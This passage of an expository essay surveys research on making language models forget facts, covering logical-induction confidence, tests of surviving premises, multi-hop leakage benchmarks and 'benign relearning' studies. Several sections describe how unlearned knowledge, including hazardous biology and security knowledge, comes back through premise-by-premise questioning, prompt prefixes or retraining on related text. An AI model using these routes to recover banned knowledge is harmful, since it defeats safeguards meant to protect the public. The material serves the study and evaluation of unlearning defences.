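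The test suggests to a designer both how to protect a fact and how the protection might fail. An AI could hold the product of two enormous primes for years without finding either one, but if someone tells it one of the primes, it can find the other with a single division. A short hint can save the AI nearly all the work, as the record t does in a justification logic.

### Confidence before proof

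An AI may also become confident of p without deriving it. Not every model of bounded reasoning allows for this. Halpern and Pucella point out that awareness limits what an agent knows but not the probabilities it assigns, so an AI that is unaware of p could still assign it a probability of 1. Models with impossible worlds work better because an agent could assign 70% of its probability to worlds where a number n is prime and 30% to worlds where it isn't, even though one of these groups is impossible.

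In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences. The procedure revises its probabilities each day as more proofs become available. We can think of these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be provable, and costs 30 cents when the sentence's probability is 30%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

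This requirement leads to a surprising result about theorems with long proofs:

1. Take an endless list of theorems that a computer can write down quickly, and suppose the proof of the nth theorem takes so long that nobody could finish it by day n.
2. Suppose that the nth theorem's price on day n is below 90 cents again and again, without end.
3. A trader could buy a share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and then buy another. Each purchase would make at least 10 cents, so the profits would grow without limit.
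4. A logical inductor's prices don't allow this. So from some day on, the nth theorem's price on day n must always be at least 90 cents.

The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar. The reasoner therefore becomes almost certain of these theorems long before it could prove them. Similarly, many mathematicians became confident of the Riemann hypothesis long before its proof in November 2026.

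An AI that is prevented from proving a fact can still come to believe it. Suppose a designer stops the AI from applying the rule about husbands' children to the Ross family. The AI may still notice that in thousands of other families, whenever it held two facts like a and b, it could prove the corresponding conclusion. It could then assign p a probability of 95% without ever deriving it, which would break a threshold ban set at 80%.

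For a single provable sentence, the theorem about logical inductors guarantees only that the probability eventually approaches 1. It doesn't guarantee that the probability will be high by any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues' procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

### Weak enough to obey and strong enough to work

An algorithm that always answers "?" obeys every ban and, as Halpern and colleagues note, never gives a wrong answer, but it would be useless. The designer needs an AI too weak to infer the banned fact but strong enough to do its job.

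Suppose the job requires derivations of up to m steps. A general limit of n steps then protects the fact and allows the job only if n is at least m and less than d. Since d is 3 for the fact about Camila, the AI could do only work that takes one or two steps. If a fact took 10,000 steps to derive, the AI could do work that takes up to 9,999. The range of workable limits therefore shrinks as the designer gives the AI harder work, and no limit works once the job requires d steps or more.

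A designer might hope to avoid this dilemma by building an AI that reasons well about everything except p. Halpern and colleagues' framework allows for such an AI. They call an algorithm complete for certain sentences and data if it always answers "Yes" or "No" about those sentences when it has those data. The designer could make the algorithm complete for every question the job involves and have it answer "?" about p. This would work if the AI had to answer only a fixed list of questions.

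With open-ended questions, the designer must also consider other sentences that express p. The ban fails if the AI answers "?" to "Camila's child is Wyatt" but "Yes" to "Wyatt is a child of Camila". It also fails if the AI answers "Yes" to "Camila lives in Leeds with her son Wyatt", because that sentence contains the banned fact.

The designer could instead block steps of reasoning. This requires blocking at least one step in every derivation of p. It is the hitting set problem again, with steps in place of premises, and it can be larger because a single support set may lead to p by several derivations. Blocking the last step, which produces p, would interrupt all of them, but the designer would also have to block every step that produces p in other words or as part of a longer sentence. To recognise all these sentences, a program would have to work out what follows from them, so the designer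 would need a second reasoner, which holds p, to check the first one's steps.

The designer could also try to keep a and b in separate compartments, as Stalnaker suggested people do with their beliefs. Jago quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that he used different parts of his beliefs in different situations. An AI might similarly use a only when it discusses weddings and b only when it handles school records.

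Jago objects that separation can't explain every failure to draw a conclusion, because someone may have all the premises of a difficult proof written on one page and still not see what follows. But the argument about Camila is easy, so separation may be all that keeps the AI from inferring p. If so, a user could defeat the ban by asking for a short biography of everyone in the Ross household, which would bring a and b together.

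Selective weakness is much more secure when it relies on a hard computation. Suppose a lock's serial number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and its combination is those two primes. An AI could know the serial number and be excellent at mathematics, but no publicly known method would let it find the combination in a practical amount of time. The designer wouldn't have to weaken the AI. The ban would last until someone found a faster way to factor or told the AI one of the primes. The fact about Camila lacks this protection, because anyone who knows the premises can derive it in about three easy steps.

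## Do language models still hold the premises of a fact they were made to forget?

Making a language model forget that Camila is Wyatt's parent doesn't enforce a ban on that fact if the model can still name Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. To check for this, a tester has to find out which premises the model still holds and whether the banned fact follows from them. Researchers have checked the second point with a fixed list of rules, a stronger AI model or the unlearned model itself, and some have skipped it and only scored the surviving premises. The choice affects what an experiment can show, because a model may hold every premise and never combine them, while a user who asks for the premises one at a time can combine them easily.

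### Applying fixed rules to the surviving facts

In October 2024, Wu and colleagues used their invented families to test how well existing unlearning methods removed the other facts from which a forgotten fact could be inferred. The data included 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They invented the data because real collections of facts had too many gaps. One, for example, listed country A as a neighbour of country B, but not B as a neighbour of A. The researchers trained four language models until they had memorised the invented facts, then made each model forget one family fact at a time, 55 in all.

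Unlearning is deep if the banned fact can't be derived from the facts the model retains using the 48 family rules. To find which facts a model had lost, the researchers asked it about each one, with questions such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" A program then applied the rules to the facts the model still answered correctly, so the language model did no inferring.

The researchers took a minimal removal, U*, in which every deletion is needed, and measured how much of it the model had lost:

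recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|, using whichever minimal removal gives the highest value.

They also measured accuracy, the share of facts outside that minimal removal that the model still answered correctly. In the family case where "Wyatt's mother is Camila" also supports p, the minimal removals are {p, husband, mother} and {p, father, mother}. A model that has lost p, "father" and Sloane Lee's job has a recall of 2/3, because it has lost two of the three facts in {p, father, mother}. Its accuracy is just below 1, because Sloane's job is the only fact it lost outside that set.

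In this example, p still follows from "mother". p can still be inferred whenever recall is below 1, because any successful removal contains a complete minimal one. The researchers' target of 0.8 was therefore lenient. But finding the best-matching minimal removal can be NP-hard, so their program compared U with only a sample of minimal removals and may have underestimated some recall scores.

They tried four unlearning methods:

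- Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the unwanted answer less likely than it was in the original model, while limiting how far the model drifts.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the fact, then subtracts the resulting change from the original's weights.
- "Who's Harry Potter" uses a similar copy to adjust the probabilities of words as the model writes.

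No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the four models. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, which gradient ascent achieved on Llama2-7b. Removing one fact this way also removed about 160 of the roughly 690 facts the model should have kept.

Removing a fact from this family network could logically require more than ten deletions, but not 160. Most of the loss came from imprecise training methods. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much harm to other facts, but pushing it further to remove the facts supporting it damaged nearby facts too. On the two Llama models, more than 80% of the facts about birthplaces and jobs survived, compared with about 60% of the family facts.

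A program applied all 48 rules, so these results show what a perfect user of the rules could still infer, but not whether the model would have made the inference itself. The four models had between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights and would count as small today.

### Asking a stronger model to judge

Fixed rules can't capture evidence that only makes a fact likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes an experiment that used another AI model as the judge and real facts instead of invented ones. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers chose 200 facts that the model already held and made it forget them.

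They then looked for facts the model still held that supported the forgotten one. Starting from the subject of the forgotten fact, they asked the model how that subject was related to other people, places and organisations, and allowed the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They kept every fact that the model affirmed with enough confidence, and followed chains of up to three facts towards the forgotten one. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the resulting network, with a measure of the model's confidence in each fact, and told it to use only this information to score from 0 to 5 how strongly the network supported the forgotten fact.

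The researchers measured forgetting as the relative fall in the judge's score, so a fall from 5 to 4 counted as 0.2. They also calculated this measure from the forgotten fact alone, as an ordinary test would. They tested 40 combinations of model, unlearning method and training format. Including the surrounding facts lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20% in most combinations, and by more than 30% in more than half.

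These percentages are easy to misread because the large ones often come from methods that had barely removed the fact. With NPO on Llama, the measure fell from 0.181 to 0.010, a drop of 94%. With another method on Qwen, it fell from 0.702 to 0.534, a drop of 24%. The absolute difference is about 0.17 in both cases.

The supporting facts that survived also varied in kind. One model became uncertain whether Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but still held that neighbouring Bernardsville is. Inferring the first fact from the second is a real step, but an uncertain one, since neighbouring towns can be in different counties. Another model became uncertain whether Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. but still held that he worked there. For a footballer, those are nearly the same fact, so the unlearning had missed a paraphrase.

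On 50 test cases, the scores given by the judge, o4-mini, correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, and the researchers found no sign in its written reasoning that it had used outside knowledge. But o4-mini probably knew many of these facts already, and its explanations might not show whether that knowledge had influenced a score. The human scores were not always sound either. For the target fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, a student gave 4 out of 5 to a chain that placed a county inside a town, while the judge gave the target 1.

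The method can make the target look easier to infer than it is if a probe records a false "fact" that the model affirmed by mistake. It can also make the target look harder to infer if the search misses real support or the judge overlooks an inference that a determined attacker might see. The results are best read as an estimate of what a capable outsider could work out after questioning the model. They don't show what the model works out for itself.

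The most thorough forgetting usually did heavy damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. The researchers checked 2,000 of these facts, none of which were part of the support. One method reached a forgetting score of 0.904 on Llama, but the model then gave its original answer on only 17.5% of the neighbours. NPO with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights, did much less damage. It scored 0.585 and left 93.6% of the neighbouring answers unchanged.

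### Cutting the paths to a fact

Removing everything near a fact does so much harm that a designer would rather remove a small set of premises, just enough to stop the model from inferring the fact. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method that searches for the premises supporting the fact, checks them, and then picks the ones whose removal does the least harm.

The search starts from one of the two people or things in the target fact. A program prompts the model for related facts and follows each one outward to try to reach the other. The model's answers don't include everything it holds, so the program also looks for missing names with the "Jacobian lens", a technique for reading words out of a model's intermediate calculations. On Gemma4-31B, adding the lens raised the share of targets with at least one supporting path from 76% to 93%. The search took about 80 seconds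 per target on Qwen3.5-27B and about 160 on Gemma.

Another language model checks whether the facts on each path imply the target, because a path can connect two people without supporting a particular claim about them. The program discards the paths that fail this check and any path containing a fact that the original model didn't confidently hold.

Choosing what to remove would normally be a hitting set problem, which is hard in general. It becomes easy because the support consists of paths through a network. Suppose the model holds the two facts about Xavier, and also that Rosa is Camila's daughter and Wyatt's sister. There are then two paths from Camila to Wyatt. The weight of each link is the model's confidence in that fact:

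| Path | Link from Camila | Link to Wyatt |
|---|---|---|
| Through Xavier | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Through Rosa | 0.8 | 0.7 |

We can think of the links as pipes and the weights as their widths. The path through Xavier can carry 0.6 units of water and the path through Rosa 0.7, so up to 1.3 units can flow from Camila to Wyatt. Any cut that stops the flow must therefore remove at least 1.3 units of width. Cutting the two links to Wyatt removes exactly that much, so no cut with a smaller total width can stop the flow.

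In a larger network the paths may cross. A computer then finds the greatest flow by repeatedly looking for a route with spare room, redirecting earlier flow where that helps. The greatest flow always equals the weight of the minimum cut, so the same calculation finds both. The computer never has to list all the paths, which may be extremely numerous.

Support sets don't always have this property. If the earlier sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} were all the paths through a network, the largest number of paths with no link in common would equal the smallest number of links to cut. But any two of these sets share an element, so the largest number is one, while the smallest number of cuts is two. No network has exactly these paths, so the shortcut isn't available.

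Treating all support as paths therefore misses some of it. Suppose the model holds that Wyatt's mother is Camila, Anna or Beth, and that neither Anna nor Beth has children. Together these facts imply that Camila is his mother, but the facts about Anna and Beth don't lie on a path from Camila to Wyatt. The cut can also be larger than necessary, because when the program joins the verified paths into one network, they may cross and create new routes that don't support the target. The cut has to break those routes too.

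### What the cut saves and what it misses

Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the seven Harry Potter books, where a model might infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both. They built a reference network of 4,122 relations from the text and chose, for each model, the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They then compared training the model to forget the targets alone, the targets and all the support the search had found, or the targets and only the facts in the cut.

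In the final test, the researchers ask the unlearned model a multiple-choice question about each premise in the reference network. No one draws a conclusion from the premises. A path scores 1 if the model gets any premise on it wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the weakest premise has fallen. Effectiveness is the path score averaged over each target's paths and then over the targets. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts outside the support for which the model's answer hasn't changed.

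On Gemma, they combined NPO with ordinary training on facts that the model should keep, and got these results:

| What the model was to forget | Training examples | Effectiveness | Local knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 |
| Targets and all support found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 |
| Targets and the cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 |

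Removing all the support broke nearly every path, but it also changed the model's answers on about four in five neighbouring facts. The cut avoided most of that damage but also lost much of the benefit. Scores on MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge, hardly changed in any of the three cases, so a designer who checked only that test would have missed the loss of knowledge about neighbouring facts.

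Effectiveness was only 0.583, even though the cut breaks every path the search found in the network, partly because the search was incomplete. It found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, while a search of the reference network found 2,794. A model may also still hold a premise it was trained to forget.

The same method did better on Qwen. Effectiveness rose from 0.555 for the targets alone to 0.883 for the cut, and local knowledge fell only from 0.948 to 0.891. But even when the average is high, a banned fact can still be inferred. If a target has 30 supporting paths and the model has lost 29, the target scores about 0.97, yet anyone who asks about the premises on the last path can still infer it.

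A model that can't answer any question correctly gets a perfect score for effectiveness, because the measure counts every premise as lost. When the researchers used gradient ascent on Gemma to remove all the support, effectiveness was 1.000, but local knowledge and the score on a set of reasoning tasks both fell to zero. With the cut, gradient ascent scored 0.690 for effectiveness and 0.905 for local knowledge.

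Part of the cut's advantage comes from more training. On Qwen, ordinary NPO scored 0.794 with 100 target-only examples and 0.926 with the 236 examples that included the cut. Enlarging the target-only set to 236 examples raised the score to 0.893, so about three quarters of the improvement came without choosing any premises. The choice of premises mattered more for NPO with training on facts to keep, which scored 0.716 with target-only examples and 0.883 with the same number of examples including the cut. With all five training methods, the cut led to higher effectiveness and lower local knowledge.

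Whether target-only unlearning leaves the premises in place also depends on how it changes the model. When the researchers retrained all of Qwen's weights to make it forget only the targets, it also lost much of the support for them. Some targets were probably premises for others, and the training may have affected similar facts. With LoRA, by contrast, target-only NPO scored −0.168, meaning the model became more confident of the surviving premises on balance.

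The method became less effective as the list of banned facts grew. With the cut, average effectiveness across the five training methods on Qwen was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The worst of the five fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths to the added facts, which would leave more paths outside the cut. A real ban on a subject such as virology would involve far more than 200 facts.

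### Spreading the forgetting to related examples

A designer could make the model forget related material to different degrees, instead of either keeping or removing each premise entirely. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) define a training example as supporting a banned fact if a model trained without that example would be less able to produce the fact.

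Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every example, so the method estimates it from how similar two examples are in meaning, which names, relations and values they share, and whether they push the model in similar directions during training. A program then starts from the examples the designer named and spreads a score outward along the strongest connections. Examples with high scores also get forgetting training, but less than the named ones.

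The researchers tested the unlearned model with paraphrases, aliases, questions about related facts and other indirect prompts. On a set of invented author profiles, GPT-2 Medium, a small model, gave the forgotten answer to about 93% of the prompts when the training covered only the named examples. Extending the forgetting beyond those examples reduced this to 47%. The largest reduction on either dataset was 49.5 percentage points. On the author profiles, answers about retained material also improved slightly, so the extra forgetting didn't simply break the model.

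Still, nearly half the prompts produced the answer. These tests are closer to ordinary use than a count of surviving premises, because the model has to reply to a prompt. But they can't separate inference from memory, since a model that answers a paraphrase correctly may never have forgotten the fact.

### Asking the unlearned model to work it out

A clearer test of inference needs a task where remembering isn't enough or where the answer takes real work. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models forget 20 well-known algorithms and asked them to reinvent each one. Like the factors of 8051, an algorithm follows from mathematics alone, so a ban on it can only work if the model can't reason well enough to derive it.

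The researchers trained the models not to reveal an algorithm when asked about it. They then set programming problems that needed that algorithm, or another equally fast one, to finish in time. The models could run code, test their solutions and read feedback on failed attempts. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All three recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, though their success rates ranged from 9% to 88%. None recovered Strassen's method for multiplying tables of numbers quickly. Together, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier, but none of the 6 it rates as hardest. When given a detailed explanation of the steps, two of the models produced all 20.

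A success could still come from leftover memory, since on average between 4% and 10% of the unlearned models' answers to questions about the algorithms revealed something. This makes little difference to a designer, because the banned knowledge is back either way. The failures are harder to interpret, because these models had between 4 and 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems, and a ban that held for them might not hold for a stronger reasoner with the same knowledge.

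The researchers also left the models' knowledge intact and only stopped them from writing an algorithm's name. Recovery rates fell by 19% to 39%. The models seem to have relied heavily on recalling a familiar name, and without one they often failed to use what they still knew.

### Testing the forgotten fact as a step

So far the question has been whether a model can infer the forgotten fact from other facts. Many multi-hop tests check the reverse, whether it can still infer other facts from the forgotten one. Suppose a model has forgotten that Camila is Wyatt's mother, and a tester asks where Wyatt's mother works. To answer by reasoning, the model needs the forgotten fact to identify Camila before it can recall her employer.

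*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, reports the widest test of this kind, with six unlearning methods and three models. In one example the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The researchers wrote questions in six logical forms:

- A chain links one fact to the next, as from a person to a country to a continent.
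- A rule question applies a general statement to a particular case.
- An alias question refers to the same person or thing by another name.
- A shared-property question asks what two people or things have in common.
- An elimination question rules out one possibility and asks for the one that remains.
- A backward question starts from a consequence that is false and asks what else must be false.

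Forget quality is the percentage by which accuracy fell. If a model answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 20% afterwards, the score is 75. A negative score means accuracy rose. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B with three of the methods. One of them, attention shifting, trains the model to attend less to important words in the forgotten material.

| Question | NPO | Task vector | Attention shifting |
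|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 60.6 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule | 63.0 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Alias | 59.9 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Shared property | 44.3 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | 31.4 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Backward | 26.8 | 27.6 | −43.9 |

Earlier benchmarks mostly used direct and chain questions. With NPO and the task vector, forgetting looked far more complete on these than on elimination or backward questions. But no form was hardest for every method, so a designer who tests one form learns little about the others. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 84.0 on backward questions and only 7.4 on elimination.

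Here the unlearned model makes the inference itself, so a correct answer shows that it can still reach conclusions connected with the forgotten fact, but not how it reaches them. The model may have kept the fact and only stopped stating it, worked it out again from other premises, memorised the final answer, or guessed. Continents are easy to guess, and an elimination question makes guessing easier by ruling out an option.

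A model may be able to answer some questions without the forgotten fact. In one backward example, from the Harry Potter part of the dataset, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that "Entity X" won't learn it. It follows by logic alone that Entity X isn't one of his students. If many backward questions are like this, low forget quality on them partly reflects a model's ability to reason, which unlearning is supposed to preserve.

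A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have failed to combine the steps. Even before unlearning, the three models correctly answered only 61% to 66% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 82% to 85% of the direct ones. Measuring the relative fall in accuracy corrects for the lower starting point, but it doesn't show why any particular answer was wrong.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) also had the unlearned model answer the questions and found a similar gap. After NPO on Llama-3-8B, the forgetting score was 0.635 for direct questions, 0.406 for questions that required two or three steps, and only 0.209 for inverse questions, which reverse the relation. For instance, a model might stop naming Wyatt as Camila's child but still name Camila as Wyatt's mother.

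Their own method scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions. It suppresses the target fact while training the model to keep its answers about closely related facts, so that forgetting doesn't spread to them. But those related facts may include the premises that Wang and colleagues would remove. The model could then fail every multi-step question about the target and still give a user, one answer at a time, everything needed to infer it.

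## Does a forgotten fact return when a model learns nearby facts?

Developers often continue to train a model after unlearning, and several teams have found that this can restore the unlearned knowledge even when the new text never states it. Researchers call this benign relearning because the new text is harmless in itself. Unlike Recovery in belief revision, it doesn't require anyone to add the removed belief back.

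When a developer removes a fact from a model and the model then learns nearby facts, the removed fact can reappear. The model may have inferred it, but there are other possible explanations, so relearning doesn't prove that a derivable fact is impossible to ban.

### Harmless text that restores forgotten answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a model learn and then unlearn facts about ten invented authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. They retrained the model on text that named only one book by each author, then asked for the others. When asked what Basil had written besides *Promise by the Seine*, the model answered "Tensor Law" after unlearning and "Le Petit Sultan" after retraining. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded when the unlearning was light, but heavier unlearning made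 the titles harder to recover.

They also tested hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They retrained the models on general paragraphs about related subjects, after removing any that directly answered a test question. GPT-4 scored the models' written answers from 1 to 10. One model, Zephyr-7b-beta, averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Five unlearning methods reduced this to between 1.06 and 2.19, and retraining raised it to between 4.97 and 6.2.

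The result depended partly on the kind of test. A sixth method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. Retraining raised the RMU model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but its score for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24.

In a third experiment, a model memorised eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. Hu and colleagues retrained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. Its completions of passages from the novel scored 0.84 before unlearning, between 0.01 and 0.23 after it, and between 0.44 and 0.78 after retraining, where 1 is an exact match with the book. In one case, the unlearned model only repeated the syllable "Hed", but the retrained one completed the sentence exactly as it appears in the book.

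Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to keep the new text from giving the answers away. They took facts that reveal nothing about one another, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that retraining should make the model try to answer, but trying won't help if the other facts are really gone.

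For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. The methods included gradient ascent, RMU and training on false versions of the facts. Yoon and colleagues reported that even training on other fields, such as chemistry, undid the unlearning of business questions.

### Three explanations

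Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Camila's child is Wyatt, and also that Wyatt's father is Xavier, so that the banned fact no longer follows from what is left. The model then trains on one of these sentences:

- "Wyatt's father is Xavier" supplies the missing premise.
- "Camila lives in Leeds" is about the same person but supplies no premise.
- "Anna's child is Tom" has the same form as the banned fact but is about strangers.

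If the model infers the banned fact, only the first sentence should bring it back. If unlearning merely hid the fact, any of the three might bring it back, because the weights still contain what the model needs to answer and further training may undo the suppression. If similarity of form matters most, the sentence about Anna and Tom should work better than the one about Leeds.

| Test | The model infers the fact | The fact was only hidden | Similar form brings it back |
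|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never held the fact trains on the same text | It gains the fact too | It gains nothing | It gains nothing |
| The fact doesn't follow from the new text and what the model holds | It stays away | It may return | It may return |
| The new text has the same form but is about strangers | No effect | Possible effect | Strong effect |
| The developer unlearns the fact in many different wordings | No effect if the premises are available | It returns less if this erases more | It returns less |

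The last two explanations are compatible. A sentence about Anna and Tom contains no information about Wyatt, so it can only bring out something the model already has. Similarity of form would explain which texts bring out a hidden fact, so it competes with similarity of topic as an explanation.

### Could the model have inferred the answer?

The most direct test is to give the same text to a model that never learned the fact. Hu and colleagues ran this test for the invented authors and the Harry Potter passages. The models that had never learned about the authors produced none of the titles, and the overlap with the novel stayed at about 0.14. But these models also lacked other facts that the unlearned models had kept, and inferring the missing fact might require some of them.

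Yoon and colleagues made a better comparison using the same collection of invented authors. Their comparison model had learned about the 190 authors the unlearned model was supposed to remember, but never about the ten it was supposed to forget. When both models were retrained in the same way, the comparison model produced none of the forgotten names. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in networks that represent facts as links between people and things. It scores each unlearned network against one trained without the forgotten facts, after both receive the same new training. Any gain the two share could come from the new material, but an extra gain in the unlearned network suggests that unlearning left something behind.

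It is also hard to see how a model could infer what came back. Nothing in *Promise by the Seine* implies that its author also wrote *Le Petit Sultan*, and no description of Hermione's character determines the wording of a particular sentence. One retrained model gave the title *The Whisper of Hearts* as *The Whispering Heart*. Hu and colleagues didn't count that as a success, but it is the sort of mistake we'd expect from a damaged memory.

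Inference is a more plausible explanation for the biology results. Facts in biology support one another, so a general paragraph may supply a premise the model needs to infer a removed fact. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the same paragraphs would improve a model that never had the hazardous knowledge. With three of the five unlearning methods, the retrained Zephyr model also scored slightly higher than the original, which suggests some of the improvement came from new information or a better style of answering.

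Random facts allow a stricter test, because nobody can infer one person's birthday from another's. One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets paired names with random birthdays, but the first version contained duplicate names with different dates. Roger's post reports that after they fixed this, retraining on some birthdays recovered none of the others. The results for the other three datasets, which contained facts from pretraining, stayed the same.

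Random birthdays should stay forgotten if retraining works only by inference, but also if the unlearning really erased them, which is how the post interprets the result. Unlike the other facts, the birthdays were random and the model learned them in fine-tuning. Neither difference is enough to explain why they didn't come back, because some of the invented book titles did, and those were also arbitrary facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

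### What unlearning leaves in the weights

If unlearning only hides a fact, testers should be able to find it without retraining the model. Yoon and colleagues asked an unlearned model for the full name of an author born in a certain city on a certain date. The model had learned to begin its answers to such questions with "The full name of the author … is". When the researchers supplied that phrase, the model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the sentence, without removing the names.

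Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They used two-layer networks, which are small enough that researchers can read from the weights what a network has learned. Each network learned a rule such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on", usually with more groups of inputs. The researchers erased one group and retrained the network on examples of the others. They counted the erased group as recovered if the network again recognised at least 80% of its cases.

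| Method of erasure | Networks that recovered the erased group | Difference from the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | At most 0.002 |
| Task vector | 83% | At most 0.017 |
| Distillation | 0% | About 1 |

A difference of 0 means the weights for the erased group have the same pattern as before, and 1 means the patterns are unrelated. Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the pattern. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only the material it should keep, so the new network never learns the erased group.

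The distilled networks trained on the same examples as the others but never recovered the erased group, so elimination can't explain why the others did. No two groups in these networks shared an input, so a reasoner who knew that every input belonged to some group might have worked out the erased group that way.

Kodama and colleagues also compared how the weights moved during erasure and retraining. After erasure with the task vector, between 96% and 100% of the average movement in retraining lay along the same line as the erasure. For a group of four inputs, an average of about 42% of a random movement would lie along that line. The measure counts movement in either direction, but since the erased group returned, the weights were probably moving back towards their starting values. Unrelated training can therefore reverse an erasure in these small networks, though language models may not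 behave the same way.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for language models. Unlearning makes the forgotten answer less likely but may leave the structure behind it intact. Training on a related subject can then strengthen that structure more than it strengthens the suppression, even if the new text contains none of the forgotten material. The theory covers knowledge a model gained in fine-tuning, so it can't explain the return of facts from pretraining.

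### Similar topic or similar form?

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to measure how the topic of new training text affects how much a forgotten fact returns. For questions about Harry Potter, they retrained models on passages about Harry, general text about wizards and magic, or "Lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler. They then measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared with the words in the same order. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the score was 0.29 before retraining. Filler left the score unchanged, text about wizards raised it to 0.35, and passages about Harry raised it to 0.49.

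They concluded that text more relevant to the removed facts generally restores more of them, but some of their results don't fit. After NPO had removed facts about famous people, text about car brands restored slightly more of them than text about films and celebrities did.

Yoon and colleagues noticed that the texts in BLUR differed in length, so some models had received more training than others. They repeated the experiment with equal amounts of training and recorded each model's best score during training. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and for Harry Potter the filler worked about as well as the passages about him.

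Mock Latin can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter, and the scoring method may partly explain why it seemed to help. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning That Lasts* that such scores can rate a false answer above a true one. If the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the false answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores only 0.17. Unlearning can leave a model writing nonsense, so retraining on almost any text might raise its score by getting it to write ordinary sentences again.

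Yoon and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with the invented authors, counting only exact names. They first retrained the unlearned model on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. This recovered none of the names in the results they report in most detail. They then retrained it on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, and this recovered up to 80% of the forgotten names.

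The text about the forgotten authors contained their names. One answer stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and the test asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. A person who had just read that answer could easily make a good guess at the name, but the model couldn't, and neither could the comparison model that had never learned about Basil.

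A test on real knowledge gave a similar result. The researchers chose ten trivia questions about Harry Potter and retrained the unlearned model on a text about Harry that fully or partly answered five of them. This had little effect on the model's scores. Retraining it on trivia about other stories, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised its scores much more. Some rose above the original model's scores, so part of the gain probably came from practice at answering short trivia questions.

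But the form of the retraining text can't fully explain why facts return. Hu and colleagues found that an unlearned model answered about 25% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly, no better than guessing. Retraining on relevant English text raised this to 48%, and relevant German text raised it to 44%, although the German sentences looked very different from the English ones. Retraining on gibberish had almost no effect.

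Yoon and colleagues took a biology article that a model had unlearned and replaced its key terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "astrolabes". Retraining the model on the altered article restored nearly all the forgotten knowledge. However, the altered text still named the enzyme that the article was about, so it preserved some of the topic as well as the form.

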